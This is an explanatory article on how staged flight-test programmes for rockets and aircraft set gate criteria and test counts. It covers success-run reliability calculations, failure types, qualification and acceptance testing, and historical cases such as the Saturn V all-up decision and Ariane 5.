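# Staged flight-test and release gates for high-consequence systems: how test counts are set and when they can be reduced

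## What test gates are for and how hardware fails

Rockets, missiles and aircraft usually come into service through staged flight testing. Engineers test parts on the ground, then larger assemblies, then the whole vehicle in flight. Before each new stage, someone has to judge whether the evidence so far is good enough to continue. A gate is the point where they make that judgement, using criteria set in advance.

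Suppose a programme planned 14 test flights. The first six have succeeded, and someone proposes releasing the vehicle without flying the other eight. Whether that is safe depends on why the planners chose 14 and how this kind of hardware tends to fail.

### The decision at a gate

A system is high-consequence when a single failure can kill people or destroy something that nobody can repair or replace. Space hardware is a clear example. *MIL STD 1540D*, the US military standard on verifying launch and space vehicles, justifies extensive checking on the grounds that nobody can recover or repair the flight equipment, so one failure may result in the loss of both the equipment and the mission.

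How much evidence a gate should require depends on what is at stake. NASA's fact sheet on launch risk matches rockets to payloads by flight record, so the same rocket can be acceptable for one payload but not another. The James Webb Space Telescope and Europa Clipper belong to a class that may fly only on rockets with a robust history, representing 95% demonstrated reliability. The next category down requires 89%. TROPICS, a group of small storm-watching satellites, belongs to a class that may fly on a rocket with little or no flight history, or on one that NASA has never certified.

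NASA's *Glossary* calls the person who decides at a gate the "decision authority", someone the agency has authorised to make important decisions about a project. Under the US Space Force's *AFSPCI 13-610*, the commander of Space Systems Command certifies that a US national security mission is fit to fly if the command buys both the spacecraft and the launch. Entrance criteria set the minimum work a project should finish before the review. The project may still have liens, NASA's word for unmet requirements that it must clear within a set time to pass.

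A system can enter full-rate production without having demonstrated its required reliability. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), the Pentagon's operational test office reported that 30% of 170 systems it had overseen since 1985 had not met that standard. Some of those systems may have been reliable but tested too briefly to show it, and the decision authority may be unable to tell them from the unreliable ones.

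A gate can pass a bad system or hold back a good one. Defence contracts call the chance of passing bad equipment the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting good equipment the producer's risk. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a handbook from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SARS), calculates both for an artillery fuze. The customer will not accept a fuze that works on only 70% of firings, and the maker has aimed for roughly 84%. If they agree to reject the fuze at its second failure and accept it if it completes seven firings with fewer than two failures, each side has a 32% risk of the wrong result. To reduce both risks to 10%, they would have to allow 60 firings and reject at the 14th failure. A smaller gap between the customer's 70% and the maker's 84% would require a still longer test, and eliminating both risks would require an infinitely long one.

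The two errors are rarely equally serious, because passing a bad rocket may kill a crew, while holding back a good one uses up time and test vehicles. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises planners to budget more test time and more units when a wrong assessment could endanger safety or health.

### Reliability and confidence

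Reliability is the probability that a system does its job on one use under stated conditions. Testers can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it from successes and failures in tests.

A vehicle with a reliability of 0.7 fails three flights in ten on average, but it would still get through six flights without a failure about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118). A gate that requires six successes in six flights would therefore reject a 0.7 vehicle 88% of the time, and a worse vehicle more often. This 88% is the confidence level for the claim that reliability is at least 0.7. It measures how often the rule protects the buyer, not the chance that this particular vehicle is good. If the programme wants to claim 0.9 from the same six flights, its confidence drops to 47%. The rule also carries a risk for the maker, because it would reject a vehicle with a reliability of 0.95, which many programmes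 would be glad to have, about one time in four.

The phrase "under stated conditions" also matters, because a reliability of 0.95 measured with expert crews following a script may not hold in the field. The National Research Council compared results for 44 US Army systems that had gone through both developmental tests, which the developer runs while the design is still changing, and operational tests, which are as close to field use as testers can manage. The developmental tests often showed higher reliability. The likely reasons are that they used highly trained operators, followed a script whose events the operators often knew in advance, included no enemy countermeasures, and only simulated some functions.

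### Why programmes test, and how many tests each reason needs

Engineers run test flights to find faults, demonstrate a reliability figure, or check the models they use to predict performance. One flight can serve all three purposes, so it is easy to lose track of which one set the number of flights.

When the purpose is to find faults, testers want the hardware to fail while the consequences are still small, so that engineers can learn the cause and fix it. NIST points out that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures, not the number of units on test, so five failures among ten units give more information than two among a thousand. A search for faults therefore has no fixed number of tests. A few severe tests may reveal more faults than dozens of gentle ones, and it is sensible to stop when new conditions no longer produce new failures.

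Demonstrating high reliability takes far more tests. Guarro (2014), in *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements*, calculates that a rocket needs 114 flights without a failure to show 98% reliability at 90% confidence, and 34 to show it at 50% confidence. Fourteen flights could not have supported either claim. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its mission stay the same throughout, which Guarro notes is generally not true of real launch vehicles.

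Tests are also used to check models. Engineers cannot fly every combination of wind, payload and temperature, so they calculate what will happen in most of them and use tests to check the calculations. NASA describes subscale test articles that are faithful enough to validate a model, which then predicts how the full-scale system will behave. Such a flight yields much more than a pass or a fail, because engineers can compare the measured loads and temperatures with the predicted ones. If the vehicle reaches its target but the loads are twice the prediction, the model is wrong even though the flight succeeded. The number of tests depends on how many distinct conditions the model might get wrong, which may be only a few.

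The purposes can also conflict. A failed flight helps find faults, but it breaks a success run, the unbroken series of successes that this kind of reliability claim relies on. The implications of the proposal to stop at six flights therefore depend on whether the original 14 came from a reliability target or from a list of conditions to fly.

### Four kinds of failure

Hardware fails because of manufacturing defects, design errors or wear, or at random in service. Extending a test affects each type of failure differently.

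| Kind of failure | Repeat the test on the same unit | Test more units | Test for longer | Test more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing fault, in some units | Little use once that unit has run without trouble | Exposes it | Helps early in life only | Brings out hidden defects |
| Design error, in every unit | Helps only if conditions change | No better than a repeat | Helps if the error acts slowly | Exposes it, if the added stress is the right one |
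| Random failure in service | Exposes it slowly | Exposes it slowly | Exposes it slowly | Helps where margins are thin |
| Wear-out | Helps as the unit ages | No help if each unit runs briefly | Exposes it | Exposes it sooner |

An expendable rocket blurs the first two columns, because every repeat flight uses up a new unit.

The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* attributes manufacturing faults to poor technique, workmanship and quality control. These faults tend to appear early. NIST describes a failure rate that starts high and falls quickly, typically over several weeks to a few months. Since only some units carry the fault, a small sample can easily miss it: if one rocket in ten has a bad weld, there is about a 50% chance that six flights will include no such rocket. When a new system does well on every prototype except one, the National Research Council suggests looking for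 a manufacturing problem.

A design error is present in every unit, so one test is enough to expose it if the test conditions trigger it. Guarro's examples include misjudging the vibration or heat that a part must withstand, choosing the wrong material, and putting faulty logic into software. Six successful launches in mild weather are poor evidence that a design is free of an error that appears only in a strong crosswind. Harsher tests can help. Gullo, in *Highly Accelerated Life Testing*, describes a method that combines temperature, vibration, humidity and voltage in rising steps to reveal design weaknesses and latent manufacturing defects quickly. The added stress must still be of the right kind, since vibration will not reveal a wrong sign in a guidance equation.

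Random failures occur at a roughly constant rate through the useful life of the equipment, for instance when an unusually high load meets an unusually weak part. When the rate is constant, only the total operating time across all units matters, so running ten units for 100 hours gives as much information as running one unit for 1,000 hours. Reliable parts fail so rarely that their failure rate takes a long time to measure. NIST mentions memory chips whose failure rates are measured in parts per million per thousand hours, so an affordable test may end with no failures at all.

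A test can find wear-out failures only if it runs for a long time or simulates long use. In a worked example from NIST, a fuel pump's failure rate rises with use, and about 30% of pumps fail within 4,000 hours, or five years of typical driving. By the same formula, about one pump in 700 would fail in a 100-hour test. Operational tests of weapons are also short, and the National Research Council warns that they are poorly suited to finding fatigue and ageing.

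Testers can speed up wear with heat or load, but the speed-up differs between failure modes, the distinct ways a unit can fail, each with its own cause. By NIST's figures for two plausible sensitivities to heat, raising the temperature from 25°C to 125°C accelerates one chemical process 133-fold and another 17,597-fold. A 100-hour oven test would then equal about 18 months at 25°C for the first process and two centuries for the second. An engineer who applies a single factor to the whole unit will be badly wrong about one of them.

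The four kinds of failure are not equally common in rockets. Guarro sorted US launches between 1957 and early 2011 by root cause and found that the known failures came from errors of design, workmanship and process, and none from a random component fault. But the usual method of predicting a rocket's reliability adds up handbook failure rates for its parts, so it covers little except random faults. Excluding its upper stage, the Titan IV had a predicted reliability of 0.9975, or one failure in 400 flights. It failed twice in 39 flights, about 20 times the predicted rate. With only two failures, the true ratio could be much lower or higher. But if the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in 39 flights would have been under 0.5%.

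### Qualification and acceptance tests

Engineers test separately for design errors and manufacturing faults. A qualification test shows that a design has margin, usually by testing it beyond the loads it should meet in service. An acceptance test checks each unit built for manufacturing faults. According to NASA's *Product Verification*, a project qualifies a design once, at the extremes of the expected environment, no matter how many units it builds, provided the design does not change. The project then runs a smaller set of acceptance checks on every flight unit to show that its workmanship matches the qualified design.

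Acceptance testing of an electronic box for a US military spacecraft includes repeated cycles of heat and cold and a 200-hour burn-in, a long run under power meant to make weak units fail on the ground. In *Tailoring of SMC-S-016 (2014), Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage, and Space Vehicles*, Welch and McCarthy (2020) let a maker with a strong record on closely similar units cut the thermal cycles to ten, at least three of them in vacuum. They allow no such cut in qualification, because they reason that a unit needs requalifying only if its design or manufacture has changed, so the earlier version's record no longer applies.

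Some faults enter after the qualification and acceptance tests, when crews stack the stages, attach the payload and prepare the vehicle for launch. Guarro classes errors in these steps as process errors, and attributes most launch failures to process and design errors.

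## Putting ground and flight tests in order

Planners try to find each fault at the cheapest stage that can reveal it, and leave to flight tests only the faults that ground tests cannot reveal. A leaking valve found on a bench takes up a technician's afternoon, but the same leak could destroy the rocket if nobody finds it until launch. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Space Systems — General Test Requirements for Launch Vehicles* (2024), which is identical to a 2020 international standard, calls for makers to do most of their testing on stands, rigs and models before they test the finished vehicle under real conditions.

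### From the test bench to a crewed flight

The table sets out a typical sequence for a launch vehicle.

| Stage | Start when | Can expose | Cannot expose | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Engineers have predicted the loads and temperatures of flight | Weak parts, leaks, overheating | Faults that arise between components | The part works beyond the predicted conditions |
| Qualification | Development testing is nearly complete | Design errors, wear-out | Rare random faults, bad workmanship in later units | The design shows its required margins and inspectors find no unexplained damage |
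| Acceptance of each unit | The design has passed qualification | Bad workmanship in that unit | Design errors that need unusual conditions, slow wear | The unit performs like the qualification units |
| Stage firing | The engines have passed acceptance | Faults in propellant feed and control, engines disturbing each other | Faults that need vacuum, flight loads or separation | Start, burn and shutdown match predictions |
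| Integrated rehearsal | Vehicle and launch site are in flight condition | Wrong connections, software and procedure errors | Anything that needs thrust or motion | The team completes the countdown and closes every problem |
| First flight, cheap payload | Ground tests are complete and the team has listed what they missed | Faults in separation, steering and ascent | Rare faults, conditions that flight did not meet | Flight data match predictions and the team has explained every anomaly |
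| Later flights, costly payload or crew | The flight record is good enough for what is on board | Differences between units, less common faults | Faults too rare for the number of flights | The team reviews the data again after each flight |

In component tests, engineers expose each part to the heat, cold, vibration and pressure of flight, usually with a margin added. The revision history in NASA's *Payload Test Requirements* (2023) includes a 2004 rule that thermal vacuum tests must go at least 10°C beyond the hottest and coldest temperatures predicted for flight. For vibration, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center (2017) instead uses a conservative prediction. It tests at a level that flight has a 97.5% chance of not exceeding, estimated with 50% confidence, and requires no margin above that level. A part that only just passes could still face stronger vibration on about one flight in 40.

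*Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (Murphy, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), a standard for the US Space Force, requires at least four test engines to qualify a new pump-fed design. One must run for four times its service life, which includes ground firings, and each of the others for twice. With four engines and a service life of 1,000 seconds, that makes 10,000 seconds of running in total. At least one engine must also burn for 10% longer than the longest burn planned in flight, and at least one must show a 2% margin on thrust and on the ratio of oxidiser to fuel.

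Four engines with no failures still leave much uncertainty about reliability. Murphy and colleagues calculate that, at 50% confidence, this result would be compatible with 0.02% of engines failing from late wear-out within one service life, 7% from random failures, and 10% from early-life faults. The programme therefore also depends on quality control and acceptance tests.

Qualification should also wait until development tests stop revealing unexpected failures. In the F-1, J-2 and Space Shuttle main engine programmes, about 90% of development failures appeared in the first 80% of development tests. Starting qualification earlier saves time if nothing goes wrong, but a late failure may force a design change that invalidates some or all of the qualification runs.

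Every flight engine then gets an acceptance firing, generally well inside its operating limits, because a harsher test would use up the life of hardware that has to fly. Inspectors check the engine before and after the firing for signs that it is wearing faster than the qualification engines did. The acceptance procedure needs testing too, so the qualification engines go through it first.

The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage, and Space Vehicles* (2014) sets out the usual US military approach, which is to qualify a design on hardware that will never fly. NASA often builds only one spacecraft of a kind and must then use the same unit for qualification and flight. It tests the unit at qualification loads, but only for the shorter acceptance durations, and then flies it. This avoids building a second spacecraft, but it means NASA can't test one until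 it breaks.

Before firing a complete stage, crews fill it with propellant and drain it again without lighting the engines. The Bureau of Indian Standards uses this cold test to check pipe chilling, tank pressure and the steps for making the stage safe after an aborted start. The hot firing that follows shows whether the engines work as a cluster and whether the emergency shutdown works. If the maker says the stage can keep operating after an engine fails, Murphy and colleagues want to see it do so on the test stand.

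The main rehearsal at the launch site is a tanking test, in which the team loads propellant and takes the countdown as far as it can without ignition. Rockets whose propellants ignite on contact with each other are an exception, because loading and unloading those propellants is itself hazardous.

Once the rocket is flying, what it may carry depends on its flight record. NASA (2008) normally required 14 consecutive successful flights for the most valuable uncrewed payloads and six for the next category down, though it accepted fewer if it examined the rocket more closely. For a flight to count, the rocket had to reach orbit and perform within its predicted limits, and the launch company had to resolve every anomaly. Programmes that carry people must also test the escape system, sometimes on a separate flight, because a normal launch never uses it.

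### Entry and exit criteria

For safety and mission success, *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) bases the decision to continue mainly on the success criteria set for the review at the end of each phase. The Bureau of Indian Standards calls for the test plan to state the conditions for starting, suspending and finishing each phase. A test is complete only if the vehicle matches its drawings, the team has completed the planned programme, and the measured values meet the customer's requirements. The team must also have found the cause of each malfunction and shown that the correction works.

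Exit criteria need to be specific, because people under schedule pressure can claim that almost any result meets a vague one such as "the stage performs satisfactorily." For a stage firing, the exit criteria might be that thrust, pressures and temperatures stayed within the predicted ranges for the whole burn, that inspectors found no damage they could not explain, and that engineers have reviewed all the data. The entry criteria might be that every engine has passed acceptance, that the cold test found no leaks, and that the stage carries the version of the control software that will fly.

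The gates come closer together in the last weeks before launch. Under NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), managers review the launch vehicle 30 to 60 days before launch, hold a flight readiness review 3 to 12 days before, and sign the certificate of flight readiness at a final review no later than the day before. About five minutes before launch, the launch manager polls the team and needs a "go" from everyone polled. Once the terminal count starts, nobody can waive a mandatory launch constraint.

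### Extending an aircraft's limits in small steps

Unlike an expendable rocket, an aircraft can turn back, so test teams gradually widen its flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which it may fly. For example, the pilot can fly slightly faster than on the previous flight, then land so that the engineers have time to study the data.

Ground tests come first. Engineers load an airframe with jacks, and airworthiness rules generally require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the highest load expected in service. They shake the parked aircraft to find the frequencies at which it naturally vibrates, then taxi it at increasing speeds to check steering and brakes. On the first flight, the crew usually flies slowly, often with the landing gear down, and tries little beyond basic handling and a landing.

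Flying faster can cause flutter, a vibration in which the air feeds energy into a wing or tail faster than the structure can absorb it. Flutter can destroy an aircraft in seconds. At each new speed, the crew therefore shakes the structure with a sharp control movement or a small vibrating device, and engineers measure the damping, which is how quickly the motion dies away.

Suppose the damping is 5% at 300 knots, 4% at 320 and 2.5% at 340. The aircraft may still feel normal to the pilot, but the damping fell by 1 point over the first 20 knots and 1.5 over the next. If it falls by 2 points over the next 20, only 0.5% will be left at 360. The team should stop at 340 and find out why the damping is falling faster, or at least take much smaller steps. If the team had gone straight from 300 knots to 360, it would have had no warning.

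The team tests altitude and load in much the same way. A given airspeed on the pilot's instruments is closer to the speed of sound at high altitude, so a speed that is safe at low altitude still needs testing higher up. To test loads, the pilot flies progressively tighter turns while gauges measure the strain in the wing. Where possible, the team changes one of these quantities at a time and continues only if the measurements agree with the predictions.

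Rockets allow few such intermediate steps. A rocket passes the speed of sound and leaves most of the atmosphere within minutes, and the ground crew cannot pause the flight to look at the data. More of the testing therefore has to happen on the ground.

### Testing the system as it will fly

The aim of the engineering rule "test like you fly", according to Murphy and colleagues, is never to run a particular hardware configuration under a particular set of conditions for the first time in flight. Tests should match flight even in details such as the propellant's composition and, for a booster engine, its orientation relative to gravity at launch. If technicians change an orifice or a valve setting after an engine's acceptance firing, they normally have to fire the engine again. Operators should also keep each flight within the conditions that the tests covered.

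Software is easy to overlook because a team can change it the night before launch, and so could test one version and fly another. NASA's 2004 payload rules guard against this by tying the deadline for finished flight software to the date of the end-to-end test rather than the launch date.

Ground facilities cannot fully reproduce some flight conditions, so engineers test as much of them as they can. An engine built for vacuum may have a nozzle too large to fire properly at sea level, so engineers fire it with a shorter nozzle and correct the results using data from both versions. They can imitate a long coast through space by warming or chilling the engine with gas before restarting it. They can set off the devices that separate two stages and measure the shock, but not in vacuum and free fall while the lower stage's thrust is still dying away. For re-entry, they can put heat-shield samples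 in a jet of hot gas, but they cannot test a full-size spacecraft at the speed of a return from the Moon.

Where a ground test is impractical, Murphy and colleagues suggest the design may need more margin. They also allow engineers to rely on models checked against tests, with as little extrapolation as possible. Resolving any remaining uncertainty should be an objective of an early flight, which should carry sensors to measure the condition missing from ground tests and a payload its owner is willing to lose.

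SpaceX lost its third Falcon 1 rocket in August 2008 because the new first-stage engine kept producing slight thrust after shutdown. Air pressure at sea level had masked this thrust on the test stand, but in near vacuum it pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation, and the next Falcon 1 reached orbit. If anyone had listed shutdown in vacuum as an untested condition, SpaceX could easily have lengthened the pause before the third flight.

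### Flying one stage at a time or the whole rocket

A programme can fly a new rocket with a working first stage and dummy upper stages, then add one working stage at a time. This makes a failure easier to trace and reduces the cost of the hardware it destroys. The alternative, all-up testing, is to fly the complete vehicle from the start.

The main advantage of all-up testing is that it tests the upper stages in flight more often. Suppose a three-stage rocket will fly three times, and its first and second stages each work 90% of the time. If the programme adds one live stage per flight, the third stage can run only on the last flight, and only if both lower stages work, so it runs 0.81 times on average (0.9 × 0.9). If all three stages are live on every flight, it runs 2.43 times on average. If the lower stages work only half the time, however, the average for all-up testing falls to 0.75,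 and the programme still uses up three third stages. All-up testing therefore makes most sense when ground tests have already made the lower stages fairly dependable.

Dummy stages can also change how the rocket bends in flight. Water is about 14 times as dense as liquid hydrogen, so a water-filled dummy with the same mass as a hydrogen-fuelled stage would be much smaller, making the test rocket shorter than the real one.

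### The Saturn V decision of 1963

NASA's engineers had developed the Saturn I one stage at a time, and those at Marshall expected to do the same with the much larger Saturn V. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, Wernher von Braun, Marshall's director, recalled how startling the all-up proposal seemed, which called for three live stages on the first Saturn V flight. His veteran engineers had learned from hard experience not to make more than one major change between flights.

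George Mueller, the new head of NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight, sent the proposal to the NASA centres on 31 October 1963 in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963). He told them that the first Saturn V should fly with all its stages live and a complete spacecraft on top. The first two flights would also test re-entry at the speed of a return from the Moon, which no ground facility could reproduce for the whole spacecraft.

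Budget and schedule reviews had just led NASA to cancel its crewed Saturn I flights, and Mueller expected all-up testing to save many months and millions of dollars. He had come from a company that supported the Air Force's Minuteman missile program, which had pioneered the method. He also wanted fewer "dead-end" tests of hardware that could not fly in service without major changes, such as a rocket with dummy stages.

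The number of flights saved depends on which plans are compared. Mueller kept six uncrewed Saturn V flights on the official schedule, with the first crew on the seventh vehicle, but asked planners to allow for a crew after two successes. Moving the first crew to the third vehicle would save four uncrewed flights and, on the memo's dates, nine months. The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967. The second, Apollo 6, had serious trouble, but the third still carried a crew in December 1968. The seventh took the second landing crew to the Moon in November 1969.

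The decision relied on extensive ground testing. NASA test-fired the stages on stands before launch, shook a full-size Saturn V in a tower to learn how it vibrated, and used another to rehearse assembly and fuelling at the launch site. Engineers lost one test version of the second stage in a structural test in 1965 and another on its stand in 1966, without losing a flight. Versions of the third stage had already flown three times on the smaller Saturn IB. The first and second stages had never flown before the first Saturn V launch, but both had been through long test campaigns.

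The Soviet Union also flew its Moon rocket, the N1, as a complete vehicle from the start, but it had no stand on which to fire the whole first stage with its 30 engines. Some of the engine valves worked only once, so engineers could not fire each engine before flight and instead tested samples from each batch. All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed before the first stage had finished its work. The N1 also had less money and a more complicated first stage, so the comparison cannot show how much the missing ground tests mattered. But first-stage failures are the kind that a stage firing is most likely to catch, and these ended each flight before the upper stages could be tested.

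### Signs of a badly ordered sequence

The clearest sign that tests are in the wrong order is a flight failure that a cheap ground test could have prevented. On its first flight in June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch, carrying four costly science satellites. Its guidance unit used Ariane 4 software that could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test with the Ariane 5's expected trajectory, which the programme had left out, could have exposed the fault.

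A less dramatic sign is that faults keep turning up one test stage late. If stage firings regularly reveal loose connectors, the acceptance tests on individual units are too weak or come at the wrong point. Welch and McCarthy want a maker's failure record to include tests at higher levels of assembly and anomalies in flight before the maker can do less testing, because defects that earlier tests missed will show up there.

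Some problems also show up in the schedule before any hardware fails. Qualification may begin while development tests are still producing new failures, or the final software may be due after the last full rehearsal. A first flight may combine several untested conditions with too few sensors to tell their effects apart, so engineers would have to guess at the cause of a failure. Sometimes the next vehicle is due to launch before anyone can analyse the data from the last one. Even if the schedule includes a gate between those two flights, the person deciding there will not have the evidence that the first flight was meant to provide.

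## Working out how many tests are needed

After putting the tests in order, planners decide how many times to run each one. When a test can only succeed or fail, as with a launch, the simplest calculation uses the reliability they want to demonstrate and the confidence level they want in that result.

### The success-run formula

Suppose a system works with probability R each time, and the result of one test has no effect on the next. The system passes one test with probability R, two in a row with probability R × R, and n in a row with probability Rⁿ. A gate that demands n straight successes will therefore pass a system of exactly that reliability with probability Rⁿ, and will pass a worse one less often. For a confidence level C, the planner needs that probability to be no more than 1 − C. The smallest n that achieves this comes from setting the two equal:

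Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking natural logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(R) gives the success-run formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The planner then rounds up to a whole number. For 90% reliability at 90% confidence, ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) is −2.303 / −0.1054, or 21.9, so the programme needs 22 tests without a failure. *Deriving the Success Run Theorem* (Jose, 2023) gives this case and the stricter one of 95% reliability at 95% confidence, which takes 59 tests.

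*Sample size required for no failures*, a page in the documentation for the Python library reliability, gives the example of a batch of LEDs that must survive a million on/off cycles. To show 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence, the manufacturer must run 2,995 of them for the full million cycles without a failure.

When the reliability R is high, ln(R) is almost equal to −(1 − R), so the number of tests is roughly a constant divided by the failure probability the programme will tolerate. The constant is 3 at 95% confidence, 2.3 at 90% and 0.7 at 50%. Halving the tolerable failure probability therefore doubles the number of tests. This is easy to miss when people quote reliabilities, because 99% and 99.9% look similar even though a 99% reliable system fails ten times as often as a 99.9% reliable one.

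### What a short run of successes demonstrates

A programme that has flown n times without failure can also use the formula to calculate the reliability it has shown, which is (1 − C)^(1/n) at a chosen confidence level C. The last column of the table presents the same runs from the maker's side.

| Successes without a failure | Reliability shown at 50% confidence | Reliability shown at 90% confidence | Chance that a 95% reliable vehicle completes the run |
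|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 32% | 90% |
| 3 | 79% | 46% | 86% |
| 6 | 89% | 68% | 74% |
| 14 | 95% | 85% | 49% |

Fourteen successes show 95% reliability at 50% confidence, but only 85% at 90% confidence. Showing 95% reliability at 90% confidence would take 45 successful flights. NASA asks for 95% and 89% reliability from rockets carrying its two most valuable classes of payload, which correspond to 14 and six successes respectively at 50% confidence. A vehicle whose reliability is exactly at the threshold has an even chance of passing a test set at 50% confidence.

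The choice of confidence level can therefore change the reported reliability more than several extra flights would. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, gives the example of five successful tests of a small explosive device. They show 99% reliability at 5% confidence, 87% at 50%, 70% at 83%, or 50% at 97%. All four statements are correct, and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them. A reliability figure is close to meaningless without its confidence level, and a programme that chooses the level after seeing the results can make the figure almost as high as it wants.

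Benedict suggests a confidence level of about 70% when engineers will combine the figures for several components into one for the whole system, because multiplying many cautious figures together gives a result far more cautious than any of them. This level is a compromise for that purpose, and Benedict accepts that costs may justify a higher or lower one. Even at 70% confidence, demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 1,200 devices for each type of destructive test.

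### The price of allowing a failure

A success-run test, which allows no failures, can reject a reliable system. A vehicle with a true reliability of 99% has a 20% chance of failing at least once in 22 tests, and would then miss a reliability target of only 90%. Allowing one failure reduces that risk but requires more tests for the same confidence.

If one failure is allowed, the calculation adds the probabilities of two outcomes. The probability that every test succeeds is Rⁿ. The probability of exactly one failure is n × (1 − R) × Rⁿ⁻¹, because the failure can occur on any of the n tests. The planner looks for the smallest n that keeps the sum at or below 1 − C. ReliaSoft's *Using the Cumulative Binomial Equation for Reliability Demonstration Test Design* gives the general equation, which adds a term for each further failure allowed.

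| Claim | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliability at 90% confidence | 22 tests | 38 | 52 |
| 95% reliability at 95% confidence | 59 tests | 93 | 124 |

With 38 tests and one failure allowed, the vehicle with 99% reliability fails less than 6% of the time, compared with 20% under the 22-test plan. The 16 extra tests benefit the maker, since the buyer's confidence is 90% under either plan. Whether they are worth running depends on how reliable the maker believes the vehicle is. A 95% reliable vehicle would fail the 22-test plan about two times in three and the 38-test plan more than half the time, so its maker should look for a plan with more tests or improve the vehicle before testing.

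The planner has to choose the number of tests and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. Suppose a team plans 22 tests with no failures allowed, has one failure, and then runs 16 more because 38 tests with one failure would also have been acceptable. This gives a bad system a second way to pass. A system with 90% reliability would pass the first 22 tests 9.8% of the time and pass through the extension another 4.5% of the time. The team can therefore be only about 86% confident, rather than 90%, that a system that passes is at least 90% reliable.

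The team can instead stop after 22 tests and report the reliability demonstrated. With 21 successes, that is about 83% at 90% confidence.

### Plans that stop as evidence accumulates

In a sequential plan, the team decides after each test whether to accept the system, reject it or run another test, using limits it set at the start. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War. It compares two hypotheses, that the system is good and that it is bad, by tracking how much better one fits the results so far than the other.

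The artillery fuze in the SARS manual illustrates Wald's method, again with a customer's limit of 70%, a maker's aim of 84% and a 10% risk for each side. The team starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.70/0.84, or 0.83, because a success is less likely from a bad fuze than from a good one. Each failure multiplies it by 0.30/0.16, or 1.88. The team accepts the fuze if the score falls to one-ninth and rejects it if the score reaches nine, since nine is the ratio of a 90% chance to a 10% one.

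Thirteen straight successes are enough to accept this fuze, and four straight failures to reject it. On average, the test takes about 33 firings if the fuze is as good as the maker hopes, 29 if it is as bad as the customer fears, and 42 if its quality is in between. By chance, a test can run past the 60 firings of the fixed plan, so planners usually set a maximum, which slightly changes the two risks. The method also requires the result of each firing before the next, which is easy with fuzes but slow with rockets.

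When every test succeeds, a sequential plan needs at least as many tests as the success-run formula gives. Any plan that accepts a system after n straight successes will accept a system of reliability R at least Rⁿ of the time, so a smaller n would lower the confidence. Showing 90% reliability at 90% confidence therefore takes at least 22 straight successes. Sequential plans save tests by rejecting bad systems sooner and handling occasional failures efficiently. To accept a system sooner after perfect results, a programme must claim lower reliability or confidence, or use evidence from outside the test, for instance through a Bayesian calculation.

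### When tests are not independent

Multiplying probabilities to get Rⁿ is valid only if the tests are independent. Jose derives the formula for an infinitely large lot, in which removing one unit leaves the proportion of good units unchanged. In a small lot, each good unit removed leaves a larger share of bad ones behind, so fewer tests are needed. If three of 30 rocket motors are bad, a sample of 16 will miss all three only about 9% of the time. Sixteen successful firings therefore show, at 90% confidence, that fewer than three of the 30 were bad. But this result applies only to that lot, which has just 14 motors left to use.

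More tests are needed when flights share conditions that affect their results. Suppose a programme flies 22 vehicles in 11 pairs, and the two in each pair come from the same production batch and fly in the same weather. If the members of a pair always succeed or fail together, the programme has only 11 independent results. Even if all 22 flights succeed, it has only 69% confidence that reliability is at least 90%.

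Real tests rarely depend on each other so completely, but weak dependence can also matter. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlation between software tests can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic reliability claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a simple way this can happen. If the procedure that generates test cases never produces the inputs on which the software fails, the software will keep passing no matter how many tests the team runs. The assessor needs other evidence to rule that out.

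A test that repeats the last one in every detail may add little evidence, so planners should spread tests across batches, crews, seasons and operating conditions before paying for more tests.

### Fewer units or shorter tests

For hardware that runs for a period of time, such as a pump or an engine on a test stand, planners can also choose between testing many units for the required life and testing fewer units for longer. How much longer the smaller number of units must run depends on how the chance of failure changes with age.

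Engineers usually describe this with a Weibull distribution, in which the probability that a unit survives to time t is

exp(−(t/η)^β)

Here η sets the time scale, and the shape β sets how the failure rate changes with age. The rate rises if β is above 1, as in wear-out, and stays constant if β is 1. It falls if β is below 1, which is typical of early manufacturing faults.

ReliaSoft converts a requirement from one running time to another by first finding the value of η that would just meet it, then calculating survival at the new time. If the test lasts L times the required life, a unit that just meets reliability R at its required life survives the test with probability R^(L^β). Putting this into the success-run formula gives

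n = ln(1 − C) / (L^β × ln(R))

The table applies it to a claim of 95% reliability at 95% confidence, with no failures allowed.

| Length of each test | Wear-out (shape 2) | Random failures (shape 1) | Early faults (shape 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the required life | 234 units | 117 | 83 |
| The required life | 59 units | 59 | 59 |
| Twice the required life | 15 units | 30 | 42 |
| Three times the required life | 7 units | 20 | 34 |

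If parts wear out, doubling the test length cuts the number of units needed to about a quarter, because a weak design would probably fail in the second half of the longer test. If failures are random, doubling the length halves the number of units and leaves the total running time almost unchanged. If early faults dominate, doubling the length reduces the number by only 17 units and raises the total running time from 59 lifetimes to 84. Most units with such faults would already have failed, so the extra hours are mainly spent testing sound units.

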